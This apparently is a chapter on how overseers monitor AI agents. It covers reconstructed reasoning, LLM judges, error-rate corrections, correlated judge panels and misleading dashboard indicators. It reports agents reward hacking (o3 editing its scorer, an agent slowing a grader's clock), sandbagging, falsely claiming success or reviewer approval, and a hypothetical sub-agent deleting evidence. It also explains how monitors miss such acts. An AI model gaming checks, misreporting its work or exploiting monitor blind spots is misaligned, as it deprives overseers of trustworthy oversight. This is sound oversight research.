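Some agents write no reasoning at all, and a monitoring tool may then supply some. Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Watson*, describe how their tool does this:

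1. A copy of the agent's model, with the same settings, receives the agent's input and output and writes reasoning that could connect them. If the model can't fill in a gap between two texts, the copy answers the input again step by step, and Watson discards any attempt that reaches a different answer.
2. Watson hides one part of the agent's input at a time and measures how much this changes the probability of the original output. Parts that change it a lot were influential.
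3. A judge keeps the versions of the reasoning that emphasize the influential parts.
4. Another model merges the surviving versions, at least ten by default, into one explanation.

Wang and colleagues count reasoning as logged only if the agent explicitly exposed it during the run, and by that standard Watson's output isn't a record of reasoning.

Watson's checks rule out explanations that ignore the influential parts of the input, but several different explanations can pass. Suppose a similar tool tries to explain why B ran its deletion script. It could produce "I was told to clean up" or "Cleaning up will remove the traces of my failed post." Only the second describes misconduct, but both rely on the same instruction, so hiding that instruction can't show which is right.

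Rombaut and colleagues compared reconstructed reasoning with a model's own written reasoning. They ran Qwen3-8B twice on 374 exam questions, once with written reasoning and once without, and used a tool called Watson to reconstruct the reasoning for the second run. On the 307 questions where both runs gave the same answer, a judge found the reconstructed and written reasoning equivalent in 212 cases (69%) and different in 95 (31%).

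The Watson paper suggests that some of the differences may count in Watson's favor, since written reasoning can itself be unfaithful. That is possible, but the comparison can't confirm it. The model may also have reached the same answer in different ways on the two runs. The 69% therefore measures agreement, not accuracy.

Reconstructed reasoning may still be useful for debugging. Rombaut and colleagues used it to write hints for two coding agents trying to locate bugs. Compared with hints based only on the agent's answer, correct locations rose from 71 to 75 out of 103 for one agent and from 33 to 34 out of 57 for the other, but neither gain was statistically significant. If the reconstruction is wrong, a developer loses little more than the time for another run, but an overseer deciding whether an agent acted in bad faith could mistake it for the agent's own admission.

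### What links and quotations can repair

Overseers need summaries of long runs, because without them a person would in practice read only a small, arbitrary part of each run. Summaries can be designed to make some errors easier to catch.

One method is to link each statement to the records behind it. In the false payroll summary, a link from "a corrected version" would lead to events 5 and 6, where an overseer could see that the two notes were identical and that B's software had sent the second. The comparison with last month's totals would have no record to link to, so the software could mark it as unsupported. This helps only overseers who look at the links.

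Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that a claim about an action can link to the tool call that performed it, but a claim about an outcome, such as "the bug is fixed", needs a link to an action that verified the outcome, and often there isn't one. In their data, 63% of claims were about actions and 32% were about outcomes.

The remaining 5% were claims that the agent had *not* done something, such as changing a settings file. No single record can prove such a claim, so the software has to search a log that covers every way of changing the file, but a script may have changed it without leaving a record.

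Another method is the extractive summary, which copies passages from the record instead of rewording them. This prevents invented wording, but the choice of passages can still mislead. For example, a summary that accurately quotes "Approved" from step 1 gives a false picture if it leaves out the withdrawal of that approval at step 3. An exact quotation can also repeat an unsupported claim, such as "All tests pass" when the agent never ran the tests.

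Tang and colleagues' work shows that a claim about an agent can be wrong even when the quotations supporting it are genuine. Their first model had to support every episode with direct quotations from the session. A second pass rejected 46% of the 29,896 episodes because the evidence didn't support the claim. In some cases, the first model had flagged behavior that the developer had accepted. In others, it had attributed a fault to the agent when the matter depended on files missing from the log. People checked 200 of the remaining episodes and found that every quotation was genuine, but judged about 7% of the episodes to be wrong.

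Reconstructed reasoning is harder to fix because there is no original text to quote or link to. A dashboard can show which parts of the input seem to have influenced the agent, but it should label the explanation as inferred.

Links and quotations also don't help readers find an event that the summary leaves out. A dashboard could list all the most consequential events separately, without relying on the summarizer. This may be practical for coding agents. Among the 355,942 tool calls in SWE-chat, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's pattern search found 1,148 commands that are hard to undo, such as forced overwrites and deletions of whole folders. That is about one for every five sessions, which is few enough for a person to read. However, the search would miss deletions hidden inside a script like B's.

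## Automated judges and the behavior rates they produce

Someone still has to read the summaries, and thousands of runs produce thousands of them. To show how often agents do something, a dashboard needs labels it can count, which usually come from a language model acting as a judge.

Errors in the record a judge reads carry over into its verdict. If the trace of the payroll run wrongly attributes the payroll read to sub-agent B, even a perfect judge would flag B. Judges also make mistakes on accurate records, and over many runs even a low error rate can add up to an alarming figure on a chart.

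### From a trace to a percentage

METR (2025) tested judges on MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, with a fairly typical setup:

1. Software cuts the transcript into chunks and adds the first five messages to each chunk, so that the judge knows what the task was.
2. The judge receives a rubric, which is a written description of the behavior to look for, and returns a score from 0 to 10 with a reason.
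3. A threshold turns the score into a label.

A dashboard can then raise an alert for each flagged run, or divide the flagged runs by all runs to get a rate.

The threshold partly reflects how much time reviewers have. METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of clean runs and reported its results at that rate. Judges rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold.

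In one of METR's examples, an agent had to make a program run faster. Instead, it changed the clock so that the grader would measure a thousandth of the real running time, and a comment in its code described the trick. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0. Its explanation was that the agent had made valid improvements without "mocking timers", although the agent had done exactly that. An overseer who read the explanation to check the score would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

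### Why most flags can be wrong

A judge's sensitivity is the share of runs containing a behavior that it correctly flags, and its specificity is the share of runs without the behavior that it correctly leaves unflagged. Some benchmarks report error rates instead. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports a miss rate (one minus sensitivity) and a false-alarm rate (one minus specificity).

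Suppose agents complete 10,000 runs and 50 of them contain some bad behavior. The judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%. On average, it produces these labels:

| | Behavior present | Behavior absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 47.5 | 298.5 | 346 |
| Not flagged | 2.5 | 9,651.5 | 9,654 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The dashboard shows 346 flagged runs out of 10,000, or 3.46%, when the true rate of bad runs is 0.5%. Only 47.5 of the 346 flags, about 14%, are correct. The judge mistakenly flags just 3% of clean runs, but there are 199 clean runs for every bad one.

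If the judge's error rates are known, the true rate can be recovered. Write π for the true rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Flags come from bad runs that the judge catches and clean runs that it gets wrong:

flagged rate = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms with π gives

flagged rate = π × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

and therefore

π = (flagged rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

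In the example, this is (0.0346 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0046 / 0.92 = 0.005, which is the true rate of 0.5%.

### When the correction fails

The correction fixes the rate on the chart but doesn't show which of the 346 flagged runs were actually bad. It is also unreliable if the judge is barely better than chance, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. When Se + Sp = 1, the judge flags bad and clean runs equally often, and the divisor is exactly zero.

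A more common problem is that nobody knows the specificity precisely enough. METR's reviewers confirmed by hand that 1,014 runs were benign. Even in a set that large, if a judge wrongly flagged 3% of the runs, the margin of error would be about one percentage point either way. A false-alarm rate of 2% would make the corrected rate in the example about 1.6%, and a rate of 4% would make it −0.6%. The data would therefore be compatible with no bad behavior and with three times the true amount.

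METR reports its results only on the runs that people reviewed. Including MALT's other 8,229 runs, which METR presumes benign, would have made the test set much larger, but METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. A perfect judge tested on those runs would therefore appear to have a false-alarm rate of around 6%.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, discussed earlier, reports severe cases of overselling and of evading monitoring, each in around 2% of sessions. A judge with a specificity of 98% would flag about 2% of sessions even if none contained a severe case. The paper's examples, such as agents falsely claiming approval from a review agent, show that agents do evade monitoring, but the 2% figure is reliable only if the judge's specificity is well above 98%.

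The judge's error rates must also be measured on the same kind of run as those being monitored. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges of reward hacking, or satisfying a test or score without doing the intended task. The test set had 5,021 items from six existing collections, ranging from single answers to long agent logs. For the four strongest judges that covered all six collections, sensitivity was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the two collections of agent logs than on the rest. The logs differed from the other items in length, task and type of cheating, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible. But a team that measured its judge's error rates on short answers and used them to correct results from agent runs would underestimate the true rate of reward hacking.

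### The 98% finding

In autumn 2026, OpenTools reported that GPT-5 had caught 98% of reward hacking in agent logs, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches (*AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*). The report was based on Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026).

Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests on MALT, with METR's human labels as the ground truth. They used two of METR's original judges, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson did not rewrite the prompt to avoid these refusals because they wanted results comparable with METR's.

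The best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) when the threshold was set so that 5% of clean runs raised a false alarm. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass.

Both figures warrant some caution. A year earlier, METR's best judge caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging at the same false-alarm rate. METR names GPT-5 as its best judge, so the same model seems to have scored 87% on reward hacking in one study and 98% in the other, both using the MALT collection. MALT has only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking, which makes either score uncertain by several percentage points, and the two studies may have used different subsets. The sandbagging examples are mostly artificial. METR told a Claude model to sabotage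 its tasks, then had another model remove mentions of that instruction from the written reasoning. Real sandbagging could be much harder to spot than these examples.

The ratio of false alarms to catches depends on how common the behavior is. A judge with 98% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 3,000 false alarms per 2,000 catches if about 3.3% of runs were bad. If only 0.5% were bad, 10,000 runs would give 49 catches and almost 500 false alarms, or about ten false alarms per catch. METR warns that the share of bad runs in MALT is not a useful guide to how common they are elsewhere, because METR went looking for them.

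Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors can't yet reliably catch nearly every case of a behavior, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. That seems right for common behaviors. For rare ones, false alarms undermine the estimate as well as the alerts. If 0.5% of runs are bad, an auditor with the error rates above flags 5.5% of runs, and almost all of those flags are false alarms. An overseer who assumed a false-alarm rate of 4.5% instead of the actual 5% would calculate that 1% of runs are bad, double the true rate. If the overseer assumed 5.5%, they would conclude that the behavior never happened.

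Hall and Thompson also recount METR's investigation of a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyze about 1,300 transcripts left by the agents. It noticed that the reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. A judge with that tendency is most likely to miss misbehavior when the agent has written a good excuse for it. Because these misses would not be random, the judge's average sensitivity would not reveal them.

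### Subtle categories

Dashboards often sort bad behavior into types, which is harder for a judge than deciding whether something went wrong. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Trajel, a set of 225 agent runs on simulated industrial maintenance tasks. A judge and a human reviewer each decided whether a run contained a hallucination and, if so, which type. A hallucination here meant a statement or action that the evidence, the task or the agent's role did not support.

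In one run, the agents had to look for anomalies in a chiller's water flow. The detection tool returned nothing, but the agent that wrote the final answer still reported finding anomalies.

For the 224 runs with complete labels, the results were:

| | Reviewer: hallucination | Reviewer: none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: hallucination | 141 | 36 |
| Judge: none | 12 | 35 |

The two agreed on 176 runs, or 78.6%. Some of that is luck, because both said "hallucination" most of the time, and two people guessing at random with those habits would agree on 60.6%. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance:

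κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.786 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606) = 0.456

The κ of 0.456 measures agreement between one AI judge and human reviewers, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Badave and colleagues call it "inter-judge agreement", which could suggest agreement among several AI judges.

The judge flagged 79.0% of runs and the reviewers flagged 68.3%. These rates were fairly close because most runs in this set contained a hallucination, but the judge also flagged 36 of the 71 clean runs, so its specificity was only 49%. If the same judge, with the same error rates, monitored agents that hallucinated in 10% of runs, the dashboard would show 55%.

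Agreement varied widely by type:

| Type | What goes wrong | Both | Judge only | Reviewer only | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An agent acts outside its role | 33 | 9 | 16 | 0.656 |
| Procedural | An agent skips or invents a required step | 78 | 26 | 17 | 0.613 |
| Factual | A claim contradicts the data | 50 | 24 | 15 | 0.595 |
| Logical | A conclusion doesn't follow | 4 | 6 | 17 | 0.211 |
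| Referential | An agent refers to something absent from the run so far | 3 | 7 | 14 | 0.176 |

The judge flagged 10 runs for referential errors and the reviewers flagged 17, but only three runs appear on both lists. A chart of the totals would hide how little they overlap. An overseer who read the judge's 10 cases would mostly see runs that the reviewers had cleared of that error, and would miss 14 runs that the reviewers had flagged.

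Badave and colleagues suggest that the last two types are hard to find because this requires comparing distant steps. That is plausible, but the rubric's wording may also have contributed. The paper defines a referential error as a reference to any entity, observation or earlier result that is absent from the run, while the judge's instructions cover only entities, systems or tools "that do not exist". An agent that cites a test result it never obtained fits the first definition but arguably not the second. The definitions of scope also differ, since the judge looked for agents that answered a different question, while the paper's definition covers agents acting outside their roles.

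The human labels are also an imperfect standard. The paper gives no κ between two people who read the same run, so part of the disagreement could come from the reviewers. It describes them as blind to the judge's output, but it also says that the file for each run included the judge's evaluation, which reviewers were supposed to ignore at first. If some of them looked at the evaluation too early, the true agreement would be lower than 0.456.

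With a κ near 0.2, the cases the judge flags in that category give an overseer something closer to a list of possible cases than a measurement. A single "any hallucination" figure that combined the subtle categories would be steadier, but it would hide that the judge misses most subtle hallucinations.

### When the trend moves and the agents don't

Since so much of a displayed rate comes from the judge, changing the judge can change the trend. In the example of 10,000 runs, of which 0.5% are bad, replacing the judge with one that has a specificity of 99% instead of 97% would lower the displayed rate from 3.46% to 1.47%. On a chart, this would look like an improvement in the agents' behavior. If the team had kept the old judge and the rate of bad behavior had doubled to 1%, the displayed rate would have risen only from 3.46% to 3.92%, which most people would dismiss as noise.

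Real judges differ by much more than two points. At the same threshold, Quan and colleagues measured false-alarm rates from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. If agents never cheated and these rates carried over to their runs, the measured cheating rate would be 2.2% with one judge and 35.3% with the other. GPT-5 Nano's scores were generally high, so a different threshold would have narrowed the gap, but someone would have to notice that the threshold needed changing.

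A judge's accuracy can also depend on whether the record includes the model's written thinking. Quan and colleagues gave judges the same items with and without it. Removing it made a small Qwen judge better at separating cheating from honest work and a larger one slightly worse. An engineer who trimmed the thinking to save money could therefore raise or lower the reported rate.

A judge may mistake an agent that tried and failed for one that cheated. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tests this by running monitors on the same saved runs with different evidence and different versions of the prompt. In one condition the monitor receives the task and the agent's final report, and in another it also gets the complete log of actions and results. The study counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes. Without that split, a team that gave its agents harder tasks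 could see its reported cheating rate rise simply because more runs failed. The study's full title reports that a more capable monitor was better at telling failure from cheating, so upgrading the judge could lower the reported rate simply by reducing false alarms on failed runs.

Trajel counts a run as hallucinated if any of its steps is. This definition is sensible, but it makes the false-alarm rate for runs depend on their length. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one step in 1,000, independently at each step. A clean run of 59 steps then has a 5.7% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.999^59), rising to 11% at 118 steps and 39% at 500. If agents simply start doing longer tasks, the share of flagged runs rises while the share of flagged steps stays at 0.1%. Averaging over steps can instead hide a serious failure, because one disastrous step in a long run barely changes the average.

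A record's length can also affect the judge directly. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) artificially extended the records of agents making bank transfers. Beyond about 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave benign runs higher suspicion scores than malicious ones, an error that raising the threshold for flagging runs can't fix.

Training a judge to be better at finding problems may make it invent them. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained models to investigate other models by questioning them, a different task from reading stored traces. They first rewarded the auditor for how concerning its findings were, then for finding a behavior planted in the target. In both cases, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Training based on comparing pairs of investigations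 worked better, but the auditor still needed practice on targets with nothing wrong with them to keep false positives low.

Labels can also change because agents receive different instructions. Transect's sub-agent labels, for example, are based on what the orchestrator asked for. All of these effects are in addition to any bias from storing failed runs more often than successful ones.

### The same evidence counted twice

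A team that distrusts one judge may add more judges or look for a second source that confirms the first. This helps only to the extent that the sources' errors are independent. Engineers have dealt with correlated errors for decades in sensor fusion, which combines measurements from several instruments.

Suppose two sensors estimate the same distance, each with an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the best combination is their average, and its variance follows from adding the inverses:

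1 / (1/1 + 1/1) = 0.5

Now suppose the second estimate is a copy of the first that arrived by another route. The average equals the original number, so its true variance is still 1. A program that treats the two estimates as independent will report a variance of 0.5 anyway, which overstates the certainty because the copy adds no information.

Circular exchange makes this worse. If two stations keep sending each other their latest estimate, and each treats what it receives as new, the calculated variance halves each round, to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, reaching about 0.001 after ten rounds. The estimate hasn't changed, but the program now treats it as nearly certain and gives almost no weight to a real measurement that contradicts it.

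Something similar can happen in agent monitoring, although nobody seems to have measured how often it does. In the payroll run, sub-agent A might write "totals checked" in a file. The orchestrator repeats this in its closing report, a summarizer copies it into the trace summary, and a judge reads both the report and the summary. A dashboard could then show four sources in agreement, all based on one sentence by A.

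When nobody knows how the errors are related, engineers can use covariance intersection. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, presents it as a conservative way to combine estimates in that situation, and warns that the assumption of independent errors routinely fails in groups of cooperating robots. For estimates a and b with covariance matrices A and B, the combined estimate c and its covariance C are

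C⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹

c = C(ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b)

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1, usually chosen to make C as small as possible by some measure, such as the sum of the variances. Ordinary fusion gives both inverses full weight. Here the weights add up to 1, so repeating an estimate adds nothing. With two copies of variance 1, the result is 1/(ω + 1 − ω) = 1, which is correct. As long as A and B don't understate the errors of a and b, C won't understate the error of c, whatever the correlation between them.

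Covariance intersection wastes real evidence. It combines two independent estimates, each with variance 1, into an estimate that still has variance 1, where ordinary fusion would correctly give 0.5. When estimating a single number, the method can do no better than its best source alone.

Covariance intersection can improve on either source alone when the sources are accurate in different directions. Suppose one sensor has variances of 1 east to west and 4 north to south, and the other has 4 and 1. With ω = 0.5, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.6 in each direction. Ordinary fusion would give 0.8 if the errors were independent. The safe estimate has twice the variance, but its total of 3.2 is still lower than the total of 5 for either sensor alone.

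### How many judges is a panel worth?

Judges are rarely exact copies, so the useful question is how strongly their errors are related. If k judges have equally variable errors and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times that of one judge. For n independent judges it would be 1/n times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

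n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The k judges are equivalent to k independent judges when ρ = 0 and to a single judge when ρ = 1. The second case matches the copied sensor estimate. As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ, so extra judges soon add little.

Two studies from 2026 measured this, both on short texts instead of agent logs:

| | Kohli | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Nine models from seven families | Five open-weight models, each with two prompts |
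| Task | Decide how two sentences are related | Pick the better of two responses |
| Ground truth | Majority of 100 human annotators | The benchmark's preferred response |
| Items | 1,000 | 1,133 |
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.206 |
| Effective judges | 2.18 | 3.5 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) also estimates how accurate the panel would have been if its members had voted independently. Kohli recorded how often each judge made each kind of mistake on easy, medium and hard items, then simulated independent votes at those rates. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real majority and 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of 1,000 items, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

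Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, as they did on 319 items, 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If judges of that quality made errors independently, they would almost never all make the same mistake. Smarter ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the judges' actual results and those predicted for independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

Some of the shared "errors" may reflect a different reading of the instructions more than a shared failure of reasoning. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators disagreed, and the judges shared a tendency to see contradictions where most people did not. The effect on a dashboard is much the same, though, because nine judges who all read a rubric in an unintended way will agree on the wrong labels.

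In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) examined how correlation between judges' votes affects statistical tests. They repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs of responses and tested whether one side was significantly better. One test treated every judge's vote as a separate observation, and the other treated each pair as one observation, regardless of the number of judges. The share of sets that were significant only by the first test was 28% in one category of pairs, 22% in another, and at most 2% in two more. A dashboard that counts ten judges' votes on 100 runs as 1,000 data points could make the same mistake and report a change in behavior that the runs don't support.

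Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 effective votes. Frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated as Gemini models were with each other. Combining frontier judges with weaker open-weight ones worked better by this measure, and a mixed panel of eleven counted as 3.8 effective votes. Kohli's upper limit of about 2.6 therefore applies only to panels with the average correlation it is based on.

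### Where fusion and voting differ

Hossain and colleagues warn that their figure of 2.18 effective judges doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In their data, the three frontier judges had the lowest effective number of any panel but the highest majority accuracy, 93.3%. The mixed panel had 3.8 effective judges and reached 91.5%.

Fusion averages numbers, and the variance of an average depends only on the individual variances and the pairwise correlations. A majority vote is wrong when more than half of the judges are wrong on the same item, and with three or more judges, pairwise correlations don't determine how often that happens.

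Take three judges and 100 runs, with each judge wrong on 20 runs and each pair wrong together on 10:

- In one case, all three are wrong on the same 10 runs, and each makes 10 further mistakes alone. The majority is wrong on 10 runs.
- In the other, each pair shares its own 10 mistakes, and nobody is ever wrong alone. The majority is wrong on 30 runs.

Both cases have the same error rates, correlation (0.375) and effective number of judges (1.7). But the panel is right 90% of the time in the first case and only 70% in the second, which is worse than the 80% a single judge would achieve.

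Covariance intersection doesn't require a known correlation and protects against the worst case, but it needs numerical estimates with variances that don't understate the error, which yes-or-no labels don't provide. The effective number of judges requires a measured correlation, so someone must first establish the ground truth for a sample of runs. It describes the panel's average behavior on that sample and doesn't guarantee anything about the next run.

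With only two judges, the error rates and the correlation do settle everything, so it is possible to work out what a second opinion would do for the 346 flags in the earlier example. Suppose the dashboard shows a run only if both judges flag it, and the second judge has the same sensitivity and specificity as the first:

| Second judge | Bad runs shown | Clean runs shown | Share of flags that are right |
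|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 45 | 9 | 83% |
| Errors correlated at 0.391 | 46 | 122 | 27% |
| A copy of the first | 47.5 | 298.5 | 14% |

The middle row is only an illustration, because the 0.391 is Kohli's average for a different task and is applied here to both bad and clean runs. The row suggests that a second judge would remove more than half of the false alarms, but that nearly three in four of the flags both judges confirmed would still be wrong.

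## Charts, timelines and status indicators

A dashboard can give a false picture even when every record and label behind it is correct. Display software reduces thousands of records to a few colors, numbers and lines, and each way of doing so can introduce a distortion.

### What a green light stands for

Dashboards for long-running agents commonly show which agents are running, idle or failed, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A well-known failure of a status indicator occurred at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A relief valve opened as designed to lower the pressure, then stuck open. A control-room light showed that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the operators took this to mean the valve had closed and did not heed other indications.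 The reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours.

The light worked correctly, but it showed the command sent to the valve, and the operators needed to know the valve's position. Another cause of the accident was that the operators cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they feared the cooling system was filling up completely. The Commission concluded that without that cut, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve open.

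When an agent dashboard marks a step "completed" because a call returned without an error, it treats the absence of an error as success. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API* gives each span one of three statuses. "Error" means something went wrong, and "Ok" means a developer or operator has validated the result. "Unset" is the default, and recording libraries should normally leave it unchanged unless there is an error. Most apparently successful spans are therefore Unset, which means only that nobody recorded an outcome. A dashboard with only green and red will probably show them as green. The monitoring company Dynatrace warns that Unset doesn't mean Ok, and says platforms like its own infer health from other signals, such as the status codes that web services return.

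Those codes can also indicate success when the answer is wrong. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran several searches on a commercial database, and every reply carried the code for success. A search for people with the rank "vp" at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 results. Writing "vice_president" instead returned zero. Writing the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter.

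The researchers then sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. When a service's machine-readable description specified the allowed values, all 111 bad requests returned an error. When the rule appeared only in prose, 44 of 61 failed silently, and any dashboard that relied on status codes would have shown all 44 as successes. Agents that ran into these silent failures noticed them in 12% of cases, and in 41% they told the user that something did not exist when it did. Several of the researchers work for the company whose platform supplied the services. The sample covers only that platform, so 44 in 61 is not a general rate.

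Some dashboards use the agent's own verdict instead. In AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks involving email, payments and other personal apps, agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that two of the four agent designs always wrote "success" when they finished, so a green tick based on that field would not show whether the task had succeeded. The other two designs produced 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, and the agents wrote "success" in 1,425 of them (76%). Those runs used older models such as GPT-4o, but more recent agents still overstate their results in other settings. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents given a single attempt at computer-aided design tasks declared 153 of 156 attempts done, but only 64% of those passed the tests.

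### Stale status

A status that was correct when it appeared can also be out of date by the time someone reads it. Radar trackers have this problem whenever a sweep misses an aircraft. One missed sweep rarely means the aircraft has gone, so the tracker usually keeps drawing the track where it predicts the aircraft to be. The operator sees a symbol moving smoothly across the screen even though no new detections support it.

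The tracker can at least calculate how quickly its prediction gets worse. Suppose the last estimate had a standard deviation of 10 meters in position and 5 meters per second in speed. If the errors are independent and the aircraft holds its speed, the standard deviation of the predicted position after t seconds is √(10² + (5t)²) meters, or about 61 meters after 12 seconds.

"Running" on an agent dashboard is often a prediction, based on a last message that showed the agent running. Suppose steps last five minutes on average and are equally likely to end at any moment. If nothing has arrived since that message, the chance that the step is still running after t minutes is e^(−t/5). That is 82% after one minute and 14% after ten, but a plain green label looks the same at both times.

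A crashed program can't report its own crash, and many tracing systems send a span only once it has ended, so a tool call that hangs may never appear. Work can also appear finished while parts of it are still running, because under the OpenTelemetry rules ending a span has no effect on its children. In the payroll run, the dashboard could mark the orchestrator's work as finished while sub-agent B was still deleting files.

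At Three Mile Island, the alarm printer ran more than two hours behind events and at one point jammed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes similar faults in a personal-assistant system built on AI agents. A program that watched for failures stopped working for seven days, and nobody noticed because nothing monitored it. Another job recorded its weekly review as written by a language model even when the call to the model had failed.

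Wu documents 22 incidents that lasted from 13 hours to 60 days while the automated indicators stayed green. A person reading the system's output eventually caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. These figures come from one system that Wu built and runs. Wu chose incidents that the indicators had missed, so the figures don't show how often indicators fail.

Dashboards can show the age of each status and change the label to "unknown" after a time limit. A short limit will mark working agents as unknown during long steps, while a long one will leave dead agents showing their last status. Designers of radar trackers face the same tradeoff when they decide how many missed sweeps should end a track.

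### When the mix of tasks changes

A headline failure rate can rise while the agent gets better at everything it does. In this invented example, the agent completes 1,000 tasks in each of two periods:

| | Easy tasks | Easy tasks failed | Hard tasks | Hard tasks failed | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 900 | 18 (2%) | 100 | 20 (20%) | 3.8% |
| Later | 500 | 5 (1%) | 500 | 75 (15%) | 8.0% |

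The agent improved on both kinds of task, but the overall rate more than doubled because hard tasks went from a tenth of the work to half. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It could easily happen in practice, since people tend to give harder work to an agent that is doing well. An overseer who looked only at the overall rate might switch back to the older, worse version.

If the two periods were swapped, the agent would have become worse at both kinds of task while its overall failure rate fell from 8.0% to 3.8%.

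The usual correction applies each period's failure rates to one fixed mix of tasks. With 900 easy and 100 hard tasks, the later rates give 9 easy and 15 hard failures, so the overall rate falls from 3.8% to 2.4%. With 500 of each, it falls from 11% to 8%. The size of the improvement depends on the mix, so the chart should be labeled with the mix used. Someone also has to sort the tasks by difficulty before seeing the results, because the correction is circular if a task is called hard because the agent failed at it.

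Published averages also depend on the mix of tasks. Advani also studied 1,730 failed customer-service runs by newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agent falsely announced success in 36% of them. That average combines 45% for airline tasks, 47% for retail and 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result. Leaving out the telecom runs would raise the average to about 47% without any change in the agents' behavior.

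### Smoothing

Many charts replace each value with the average of the values around it. Suppose an agent normally deletes one file a minute and then deletes 60 in a single minute. A 30-minute moving average shows (60 + 29) / 30, or about three deletions a minute, for half an hour. The agent looks slightly busier than usual, and an alert set at 20 a minute never goes off. If each average covers the minutes on both sides, the line starts to rise about 15 minutes before the burst. An overseer could then mistake something that happened in those 15 minutes for a response to the deletions.

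Radar trackers smooth their estimates because radar measures positions with random error. A log's count of deletions usually has no such error, so smoothing it removes real behavior. Averaging makes more sense for failure rates based on few runs. If agents complete 20 runs a day and each run has a 5% chance of failing, more than a third of days will have no failures, and a daily chart will jump around by chance. For counts of risky actions, a chart can plot the highest per-minute count in each period next to the average.

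### Turns and time

A timeline can space events by clock time or, like Transect's, by the agent's turns (its outputs). Suppose an agent takes 40 turns in two minutes, waits three hours for an approval, and then takes ten more turns in one minute. On an axis of turns, the first two minutes take up four-fifths of the chart and the three-hour wait disappears. Someone who read the axis as time would think the agent had worked at an even pace, and might blame a colleague for not stepping in during the first 40 turns, which lasted only two minutes.

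A time axis has the opposite weakness. On a chart 1,000 pixels wide, the first 40 outputs would share about 11 pixels and look like a single mark. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that offers both an ordered list of events and a timeline spaced by clock time. Counting turns causes another problem when there are several agents, because one agent's tenth turn may come hours after another's. If the chart lines up turns by number, the agents seem to have acted at the same time.

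### Events side by side

Placing events next to each other can suggest that one caused the other. On a shared timeline of the payroll run, A's reading of the payroll file might appear directly above B's post to the public page. Both marks are correctly placed and named, but the arrangement suggests that data passed from A to B when none did. Roberts raised a similar point about the timeline in the Vincennes inquiry.

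Long runs contain so many events that some are almost certain to fall near a change in the agent's activity by coincidence. The research run that Pilditch and colleagues examined had 57 messages from a human operator and eight context compactions. Their software aligns such events with changes in the agent's activity, so a reviewer can notice when a change comes near a compaction and then read both passages in the transcript.

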